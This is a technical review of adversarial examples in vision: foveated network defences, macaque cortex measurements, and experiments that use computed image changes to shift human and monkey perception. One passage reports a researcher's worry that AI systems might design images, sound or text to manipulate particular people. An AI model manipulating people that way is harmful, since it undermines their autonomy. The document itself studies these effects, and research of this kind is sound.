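For photographs, the bound on the screen guarantees nothing, and adding retinal terms helps only a little. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, and averaging removes some of this repetition, so photographs should spread more evenly over cell responses than over pixels. But even the ImageNet photographs that Guth and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, which already involves a good deal of averaging, cluster far too tightly for the bound to be useful.

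Because neighbouring points in a photograph resemble each other, the cell loses little of the photograph by averaging them. Averaging removes a checkerboard added to a patch of sky but leaves the sky almost unchanged, so foveated sampling can weaken many computed changes more than it weakens the scene. *FOVI* (2026) simulates the human pattern of sampling for neural networks and shows that coarse sampling can preserve much of a photograph's content. Its largest version named the correct category out of a thousand for 84% of ImageNet photographs while using relatively few pixels.

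An image change that the eye loses in one glance may get through in the next. For example, the fovea can resolve the squares of the checkerboard if the viewer looks straight at it from close enough. When the viewer's eyes are free to move, an attacker can use every direction of change that the eye passes on from at least one fixation. A brief glimpse with a fixed gaze leaves the attacker the fewest directions.

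### Networks with artificial foveas

Several groups have put a simulated eye in front of a network and attacked the two together. The attacker in these tests can calculate how a change to the image passes through the simulated eye, so the results show whether foveation helps a given network beyond hiding the attack's target.

Reddy and colleagues resampled each photograph most densely at a chosen point and more sparsely around it, following the distribution of cones in primates. The network processed the photograph from five such points in turn and averaged its predictions. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network that also received five regions of the picture, to separate the effect of foveation from that of sampling several times. The attacks altered the picture in 5 or 20 steps to cause an error, keeping the change to each pixel value within a set limit. For limits of up to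 0.02 of the brightness range, or 5 levels, foveated sampling and a second mechanism improved accuracy by 0% to about 30%, depending on the attack and the pictures. The advantage faded with larger changes, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy was near zero at a limit of 0.05, or 13 levels. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the foveated network was slightly more accurate than the comparison network, at 62.9% against 61.3%.

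The second mechanism imitates the visual cortex, where cells that respond to the same place pool signals from areas of different sizes. Reddy and colleagues cite an estimate of five sizes at the fovea, from 1.3 to 21 minutes of arc across, so even at the sharpest point of vision some cells average over wide patches. A network that received crops of four sizes around each point was about as robust as the one with foveated sampling, but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

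Shah and Raj blurred the picture instead of resampling it. Their front end, R-Blur, adds random noise to imitate the irregular firing of receptors, then blurs the picture and reduces its colour, both increasingly with distance from the point of gaze. Another network, which predicts where people look, chose five points of gaze. Their attacks on ImageNet pictures changed each pixel value by at most 2 levels, or the whole picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 2. The attacks took 25 steps, and more steps hardly lowered the accuracy further.

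| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| Foveated resampling, as in Reddy and colleagues | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| Front end modelled on the primary visual cortex | 68.7% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary network trained on attacked pictures | 61.3% | 43.5% |

Blurring protected the network better than resampling did, as one would expect from the averaging cell. But R-Blur also includes noise, and when Shah and Raj removed its parts one at a time, the noise during training mattered most, followed by the blur that grows towards the edge. A uniform blur across the whole picture, about as strong as the strongest blur at the edge, helped only slightly and reduced accuracy. Looking at five points was markedly better than looking at one. Reducing the colour mattered least.

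To check that the gains were real, Shah and Raj also certified the network by randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. R-Blur trained without noise still achieved more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with it, so the blur and the loss of colour contribute some robustness by themselves.

Other designs give similar results. Shah and Raj cite a 2021 network by Gant and colleagues that scrambles textures away from the point of gaze, in a way people do not notice in peripheral vision. It reached 40% accuracy against a 5-step attack with a limit of 0.005 of the range, a weaker test than the 25-step attack with a limit of 0.008 on which R-Blur got close to 50%. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports an average gain of 27% over a standard network across 12 kinds of attack,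 though such an average depends heavily on how strong each attack was. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) simulates the retina and the relay station between it and the cortex. This improved resistance to common image corruptions, adding to the gain from a simulated visual cortex. Resistance to corruptions, like resistance to noise, is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial changes.

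Attacks limited to 0.004 of the range, or one level out of 256, cut R-Blur's accuracy on the two larger collections of photographs to between 18% and 22%. A foveated network therefore still fails at changes far smaller than the 9 levels that half of Sen and colleagues' viewers did not notice in the panda photograph. If people resist such changes, foveation as these groups have modelled it explains only part of their resistance. Training on attacked pictures made an ordinary network more robust than any imitation of the eye did.

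### What the monkey's visual cortex responds to

The brain discards further detail from the signal the eye sends. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, analysed recordings from 166 cells in the primary visual cortex of two macaques that viewed 1,450 natural scenes and several thousand artificial pictures. They asked how many dimensions the responses to natural scenes occupy and how fine a pattern the cells prefer.

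For the first question, Kong and colleagues split the variation in the responses into principal components, ordered from largest to smallest. In many such systems, the variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k^α. When α is small, much of the variation lies in the late components, which tend to reflect fine details of the picture. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, if α is below 1, a minute change in the picture could change the responses without limit. Stringer and colleagues had measured an α of about 1 in roughly 10,000 mouse cells. Kong and colleagues found about 1 in the macaques too, although they warn that 166 cells may be too few for the estimate to have converged.

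The participation ratio, the measure that Salvatore and colleagues used for the pictures a network accepts, depends strongly on the exponent. In the idealised case of 10,000 components that follow the formula exactly, the ratio is about 58 when α = 1 and about 4,000 when α = 0.5. A population of 10,000 cells can therefore vary mostly along a few dozen directions, far fewer than the number of signals that reach the brain.

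The networks had exponents well below 1. Networks trained on attacked pictures had slightly higher exponents than ordinary networks of the same design, as the theory predicts. But across 40 networks, the exponent was only weakly correlated with accuracy under attack (0.36), and even that relation depended on the statistical method. Accuracy under attack was more strongly correlated (0.77) with how accurately a network's internal responses predicted those of the macaque cells.

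An exponent of at least 1 does not make an observer safe, either, because sharp labels on smoothly changing responses still leave borders.

Kong and colleagues showed neural networks striped patches of varying fineness and recorded which ones each unit preferred. Many units in ordinary networks preferred the finest stripes tested, about 9 cycles per degree, whereas relatively few cells in the part of the macaque cortex that serves the fovea do. Networks trained on adversarial examples were somewhat closer to the monkeys, though the difference was small for one of the two designs compared in detail. Kong and colleagues conclude that the visual system resists tiny changes partly by ignoring fine detail.

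Their evidence comes from networks, and no monkey in the study saw an attacked picture. The paper states that humans are by definition invariant to adversarial changes, which is the claim at issue here. The finding also suggests where to look for changes that would work on people. Kong and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues, who found that networks trained on attacked pictures become less sensitive to fine noise but more sensitive to coarser noise. The averaging cell responds similarly, since it blocks the checkerboard and passes the broad change in brightness.

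An attacker who wants to fool a person can therefore ignore fine patterns and search among the coarse ones that the eye transmits. Placing a simulated retina in front of the networks restricts the search automatically, because changes that the retina discards don't affect the networks. Reddy and colleagues note that retinal sampling has already helped to compute images that make people less accurate when they have little time to look.

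## Experiments that try to fool people and monkeys with small changes

An experiment bears on the theorems if it measures how many natural images an attacker can change, how far each one has to move, and whether the viewer's label flips. The theorems imply errors near most inputs, so a single illusion is little evidence. A successful attack also means little unless its distance is measured, because each guarantee starts at a particular distance. Both definitions of an adversarial example require a new label, and a viewer who always called a picture a cat and now does so 99 times in 100 has not given it one.

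The experimenters measured the size of their changes in different ways, so for comparison each size below also appears as a percentage of the cube's diameter. A change of 10% moves a typical value by about 26 levels out of 256.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, each with a simulated retina in front of it, and showed the altered photographs to 38 people. Each photograph was about 14 degrees wide and appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashing masks. The viewer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". No value in the picture changed by more than 32 levels, so the change was at most 12.5% of the diameter. As a control, the researchers added the same pattern upside down, which damages the picture about as much but hardly affects networks.

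Viewers were less accurate with the computed pattern than with the upside-down one in 61 of the 91 combinations of viewer and task. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. It reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control.

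Extra errors could mean only that the computed pattern hid something important, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. With changes of up to 40 levels, people chose the intended answer more than half the time in all three pairs of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage). The pattern therefore favoured a particular answer, beyond any damage it did to the picture.

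Elsayed and colleagues report that their pictures generally did not fool people who had time to look. They suggest that either the brain's slower feedback connections make people robust when they have more time, or people remain vulnerable, but to changes that these networks can't find. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and found error rates of 13.5% with the computed pattern and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that the pattern may have covered parts of the animal that viewers needed to identify it.

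### Unhurried choices between near-identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels per value (0.8% to 6.3% of the diameter), and let people look for as long as they liked. Viewers saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Three such experiments had nearly 400 participants each.

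The most convincing of these experiments took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck and changed one copy towards "cat" and another towards "truck". Viewers judged which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks, and which looked more like a truck in others. A viewer who just preferred the less distorted picture would pick the same one both times, but people's choices followed the question. Averaged over all sizes of change, they chose the version that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. For changes of 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that had played no part in computing the changes made the matching choice 85.3% of the time.

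Shifting people's choices by two percentage points is a much smaller effect than changing the label they give a picture. Because the two versions are nearly identical, a very weak signal can affect which one the viewer chooses. If random variation in the viewer's judgement follows a normal curve, moving a choice from 50% to 52% takes a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the rate at which someone correctly names a clear picture from 99% to 98.9%. Consistent with this, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when they labelled altered pictures one at a time, even at 16 levels. The experiments with pairs therefore show that human vision responds to these changes, but they do not produce adversarial examples for people under either definition.

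### Changes designed on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) did flip people's labels in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed the changes on robust networks, which had been trained on attacked pictures. The photographs had 224 by 224 pixels, so the diameter of the image space was 388, and two ordinary photographs were typically about 130 apart. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask and then chose among nine kinds of animal.

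With a change of Euclidean length 30 (7.7% of the diameter), about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. Random changes of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did changes computed on an ordinary network. When Gaziv and colleagues steered a picture towards a chosen category, people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same length made by blending in a photograph from the target category had no effect.

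The 90% is hard to interpret by itself because viewers had to choose one of nine buttons, with no "none of these" option. If the change had destroyed the animal completely and everyone had guessed, about 89% of the answers would have been wrong. The 60% for chosen targets is too high for pure guessing, so viewers must often have seen something that resembled the target. But choosing an animal doesn't always mean seeing it. When the attack started from static, people picked the target 70% of the time, although for some categories the altered static did not look convincingly like the animal.

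This is also the best evidence on how many images are vulnerable. If 90% of all answers changed, at least 80% of the pictures must have lost the original label for most viewers. The starting photographs were picked at random from the nine categories, not chosen for being easy to change. The aimed attack worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%). The unaimed attack did not depend on haste, since varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. That favours the second of Elsayed and colleagues' two explanations, at least for viewing times under a second.

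These results satisfy the label-change definition. It is less clear whether they satisfy the error-region definition, because a change of length 30 may alter what the picture shows. The squared distance between two typical photographs is 130², so an attacker with a budget of 30² could replace about 5% of one photograph with the matching part of another. That is a patch of roughly 52 by 52 pixels, large enough to hold a small frog. *Adversarially trained neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument by Tramèr and colleagues that above a distance of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in an object, without any model of the brain. A viewer who sees a frog in an altered photograph of a dog is wrong if the correct answer is what stood in front of the camera, but could be right if the correct answer is what a careful viewer would say.

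### Faces, and neurons in monkeys

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to make human faces look like monkey faces and vice versa. One of their methods used a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in a monkey's face-selective areas. They altered a human face until the network predicted the response that monkey faces usually cause. People then saw the altered picture for at least a second and classified it as human or monkey.

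People called 64% of these altered human faces monkeys at the largest size tested, an average change of 28 levels (11% of the diameter). With blurring, noise and other untargeted damage of the same size, the figure was at most 14%. Yuan and colleagues estimated that half of the pictures would switch from human to monkey at about 27 levels, and from monkey to human at 23. Changes computed on 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect on people.

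Yuan and colleagues estimated that the networks' thresholds were more than 100 times lower than people's in squared distance. In distance, people needed a change 11 to 19 times as large as the networks did. Even this ratio probably overstates human robustness, as the researchers acknowledge, because it is much easier to optimise an attack against a network than against a person.

They also showed the pictures to two monkeys while recording from face-selective neurons, and trained a program to tell from the neurons' responses whether a face was human or monkey. With the best method, the program labelled about 21% of the altered human faces "monkey", which was not clearly more than the 16% for that method's upside-down control. For monkey faces altered to look human, ordinary damage also changed the program's answer, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

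Guo and colleagues obtained a stronger effect with smaller changes. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that serves object recognition. They used a network that predicted each site's response to compute changes that should raise or lower that response as much as possible. They did this over six days, updating the network with the monkey's actual responses after each day's recording.

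- The sites responded to changes of length 1, or 0.3% of the diameter. In a separate test, 50 online participants who had to say whether two pictures were identical were right 51% of the time at this size, which is no better than guessing.
- At a length of about 4, a picture from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as pictures from its favourite category.
- The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks trained on attacked pictures.

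Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended this to producing chosen patterns of activity across about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 times the sites' normal spread of responses, and about two and a half times as large as the unintended shift. The researchers describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye. The method also worked on rapid sequences of eight views of a scene, which imitated the way the eyes jump around. The attacker computed a new change for each view, and the model predicted that no single change would have worked on every picture. Eye movements therefore don't protect neurons from an attacker who can predict where the eyes will land.

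The monkeys in these studies only had to fixate on a point, so the recordings show how their neurons responded but not how the animals would have labeled the images. Guo and colleagues ask how perception can seem so stable when the responses of individual neurons are so easily changed. They suggest that later stages of the brain may correct the errors, or that people and monkeys may be less robust than commonly assumed. The 2023 experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo supports the second suggestion, but only for image changes several times larger than those Guo and colleagues used.

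*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports attacks on networks fitted to brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. It does not settle the matter, because the attacks targeted the networks rather than the people, and the researchers note that nobody knows how such patterns affect the brain's own responses.

### Where people and robust networks disagree

The newest study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tests whether robust networks draw the borders between categories in the same places as people. It used an image generator, rather than slight changes to photographs, to create 1,008 pictures to which two robust networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

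Each of the four networks agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority verdict of other people predicted those choices 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average of about 50% follows from the design, because each picture sets two networks with opposite answers against each other and the viewer must choose one. The informative result is that none of the four did better than the rest. A network whose category boundaries matched people's would have scored around 85%, and the others would have fallen below 50%. A second comparison avoids this constraint by using seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

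The networks that Gaziv and colleagues used to fool people are therefore probably imperfect guides to human borders, and the nearest border may be closer than the ones they found. This inference is weakened by a difference in training. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand a limited change to each value, whereas the networks that worked best for Gaziv and colleagues were trained against changes of limited Euclidean length. Gaziv and colleagues found that the first kind of training gave weaker control over what people reported.

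*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures that neural networks were uncertain about and found that people took longer over the ones they disagreed about. It then selected pictures to steer particular individuals' choices. Pictures that are ambiguous to begin with help locate a person's perceptual boundaries, but they do not show how close those boundaries are to a clear photograph.

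### Measured and guaranteed distances

The table places the experiments beside the cube theorem's guarantees for photographs.

| Size, as a share of the diameter | What happens at that size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Monkey neurons respond; people cannot detect the change | Experiment, Guo and colleagues |
| 0.8% | 52% of forced choices follow the attack | Experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues |
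| 7.7% | About 90% of labels change | Experiment, Gaziv and colleagues |
| 9% to 11% | Half of the faces switch between human and monkey | Experiment, Yuan and colleagues |
| Up to 12.5% | 4 to 9 points more errors after a glimpse | Experiment, Elsayed and colleagues |
| 29% or more | Guarantee begins for a viewer who still recognises a cat in noise of σ = 0.04 | Cube theorem, allowing for the size of the accepted set |
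| 101% | Guarantee begins if all we know is that the label covers at most half of the cube | Cube theorem with the density bound |

People's labels flipped at about a quarter of the smallest distance at which the theorem could guarantee anything for such a viewer, so the theorem did not predict whether they would flip.

Other theorems give shorter distances, but for different sets of pictures. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, Dai and Gifford's Euclidean formula gives a distance of about 6.3, or 1.6% of the diameter. It applies to 99% of all the pictures a person would label, nearly all of which are full of noise, and no experiment here sampled from that set. The attacks that started from noise do not test the theorem, because they turned unlabelled pictures into labelled ones and it covers only the opposite direction. The Gaussian inequality gives much shorter distances for noisy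 versions of a single photograph, but none of these experiments measured how often a person mislabels such versions and then attacked them.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues comes closest to the measured sizes. If a smooth process generated the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the theorem would guarantee that half of them lie within a certain distance of a picture with a different label. That distance is at least about 6.5% of the diameter, which is close to Gaziv and colleagues' 7.7%. The agreement proves little, because the guaranteed distance could be larger than 6.5% and the figure depends on an assumption about how images arise.

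Fawzi and colleagues and Pal and colleagues both infer properties of natural images from the premise that people resist small changes. Given the measured distances, that premise no longer holds for changes of 7.7% of the diameter, at least when people see an image for less than a second, but it may still hold at 1%.

### Why an attack can neither confirm nor refute a theorem

The theorems are proved, but whether human vision meets their conditions is an open question. A successful attack does not show that it does, because the flips could have a cause unrelated to high-dimensional geometry. Veerabadran and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people and networks learn from similar scenes and may come to rely on the same faint regularities. They mention the claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with errors in noise, human or machine, must have adversarial examples,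 and point out that this would not make people and networks vulnerable to the same ones. The experiments found this overlap, which no inevitability theorem predicts. An attack can also succeed because the altered picture really shows something else.

A failure to fool people or monkeys is equally inconclusive, because a better model might find changes that work. In the 2023 experiment, changes computed on an ordinary network barely affected people, while changes computed on a robust network from the same photographs and at the same distance altered 90% of their answers. Had the researchers tried only the ordinary network, they would have concluded that people could not be fooled at that distance. Guo and colleagues found that the effect of changes of length 1 on a single monkey grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second and sixth days of recording, because the model that guided the search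 had improved.

Even a perfect search that found nothing at 7.7% would not contradict a guarantee that begins at 29%. To refute the claim that a theorem covers people, an experimenter would have to rule out every change up to a size beyond the guaranteed distance. No sequence of trials could do that in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

### Shared weakness or large gap

Some researchers read these results as evidence that brains and networks share weaknesses. Google DeepMind (2024) described the work by Veerabadran and colleagues as highlighting a similarity between human and machine vision. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of that study and of the one by Elsayed and colleagues, worried in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) that AI systems might one day design images, sound and text to manipulate particular people. He took the bias at 2 levels as a hint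 that brains are open to such control. He also had the audience vote on a pair of altered pictures, and by his estimate about 50% more hands went up for the one altered towards "cat". That is about 60% of the votes, well above the 52% in the experiment, so a vote on one pair is a poor guide to the typical effect.

Others stress how much smaller the human effect is. Yuan and colleagues emphasise the difference in thresholds, and Reznik and colleagues the difference in borders. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) compared people's judgements with those of machines on pictures that fool the machines, and found some agreement. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a reply by Dujmović and colleagues, who argue that this agreement is weak and depends on which pictures the experimenters choose. Veerabadran and colleagues also say that, in their own results, human perception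 changes far less dramatically than networks do, though a weak bias in each person could still add up reliably across a population.

Much of the disagreement depends on which networks people are compared with. People needed changes 11 to 19 times as large as the ordinary networks did in Yuan and colleagues' study, but only about twice as large as the robust networks did in Gaziv and colleagues' study. Researchers also disagree about what counts as small. Changes that people cannot notice have so far shifted their choices by a few percentage points at most, while changes that alter the label people give an image are large enough to draw a different animal into it.
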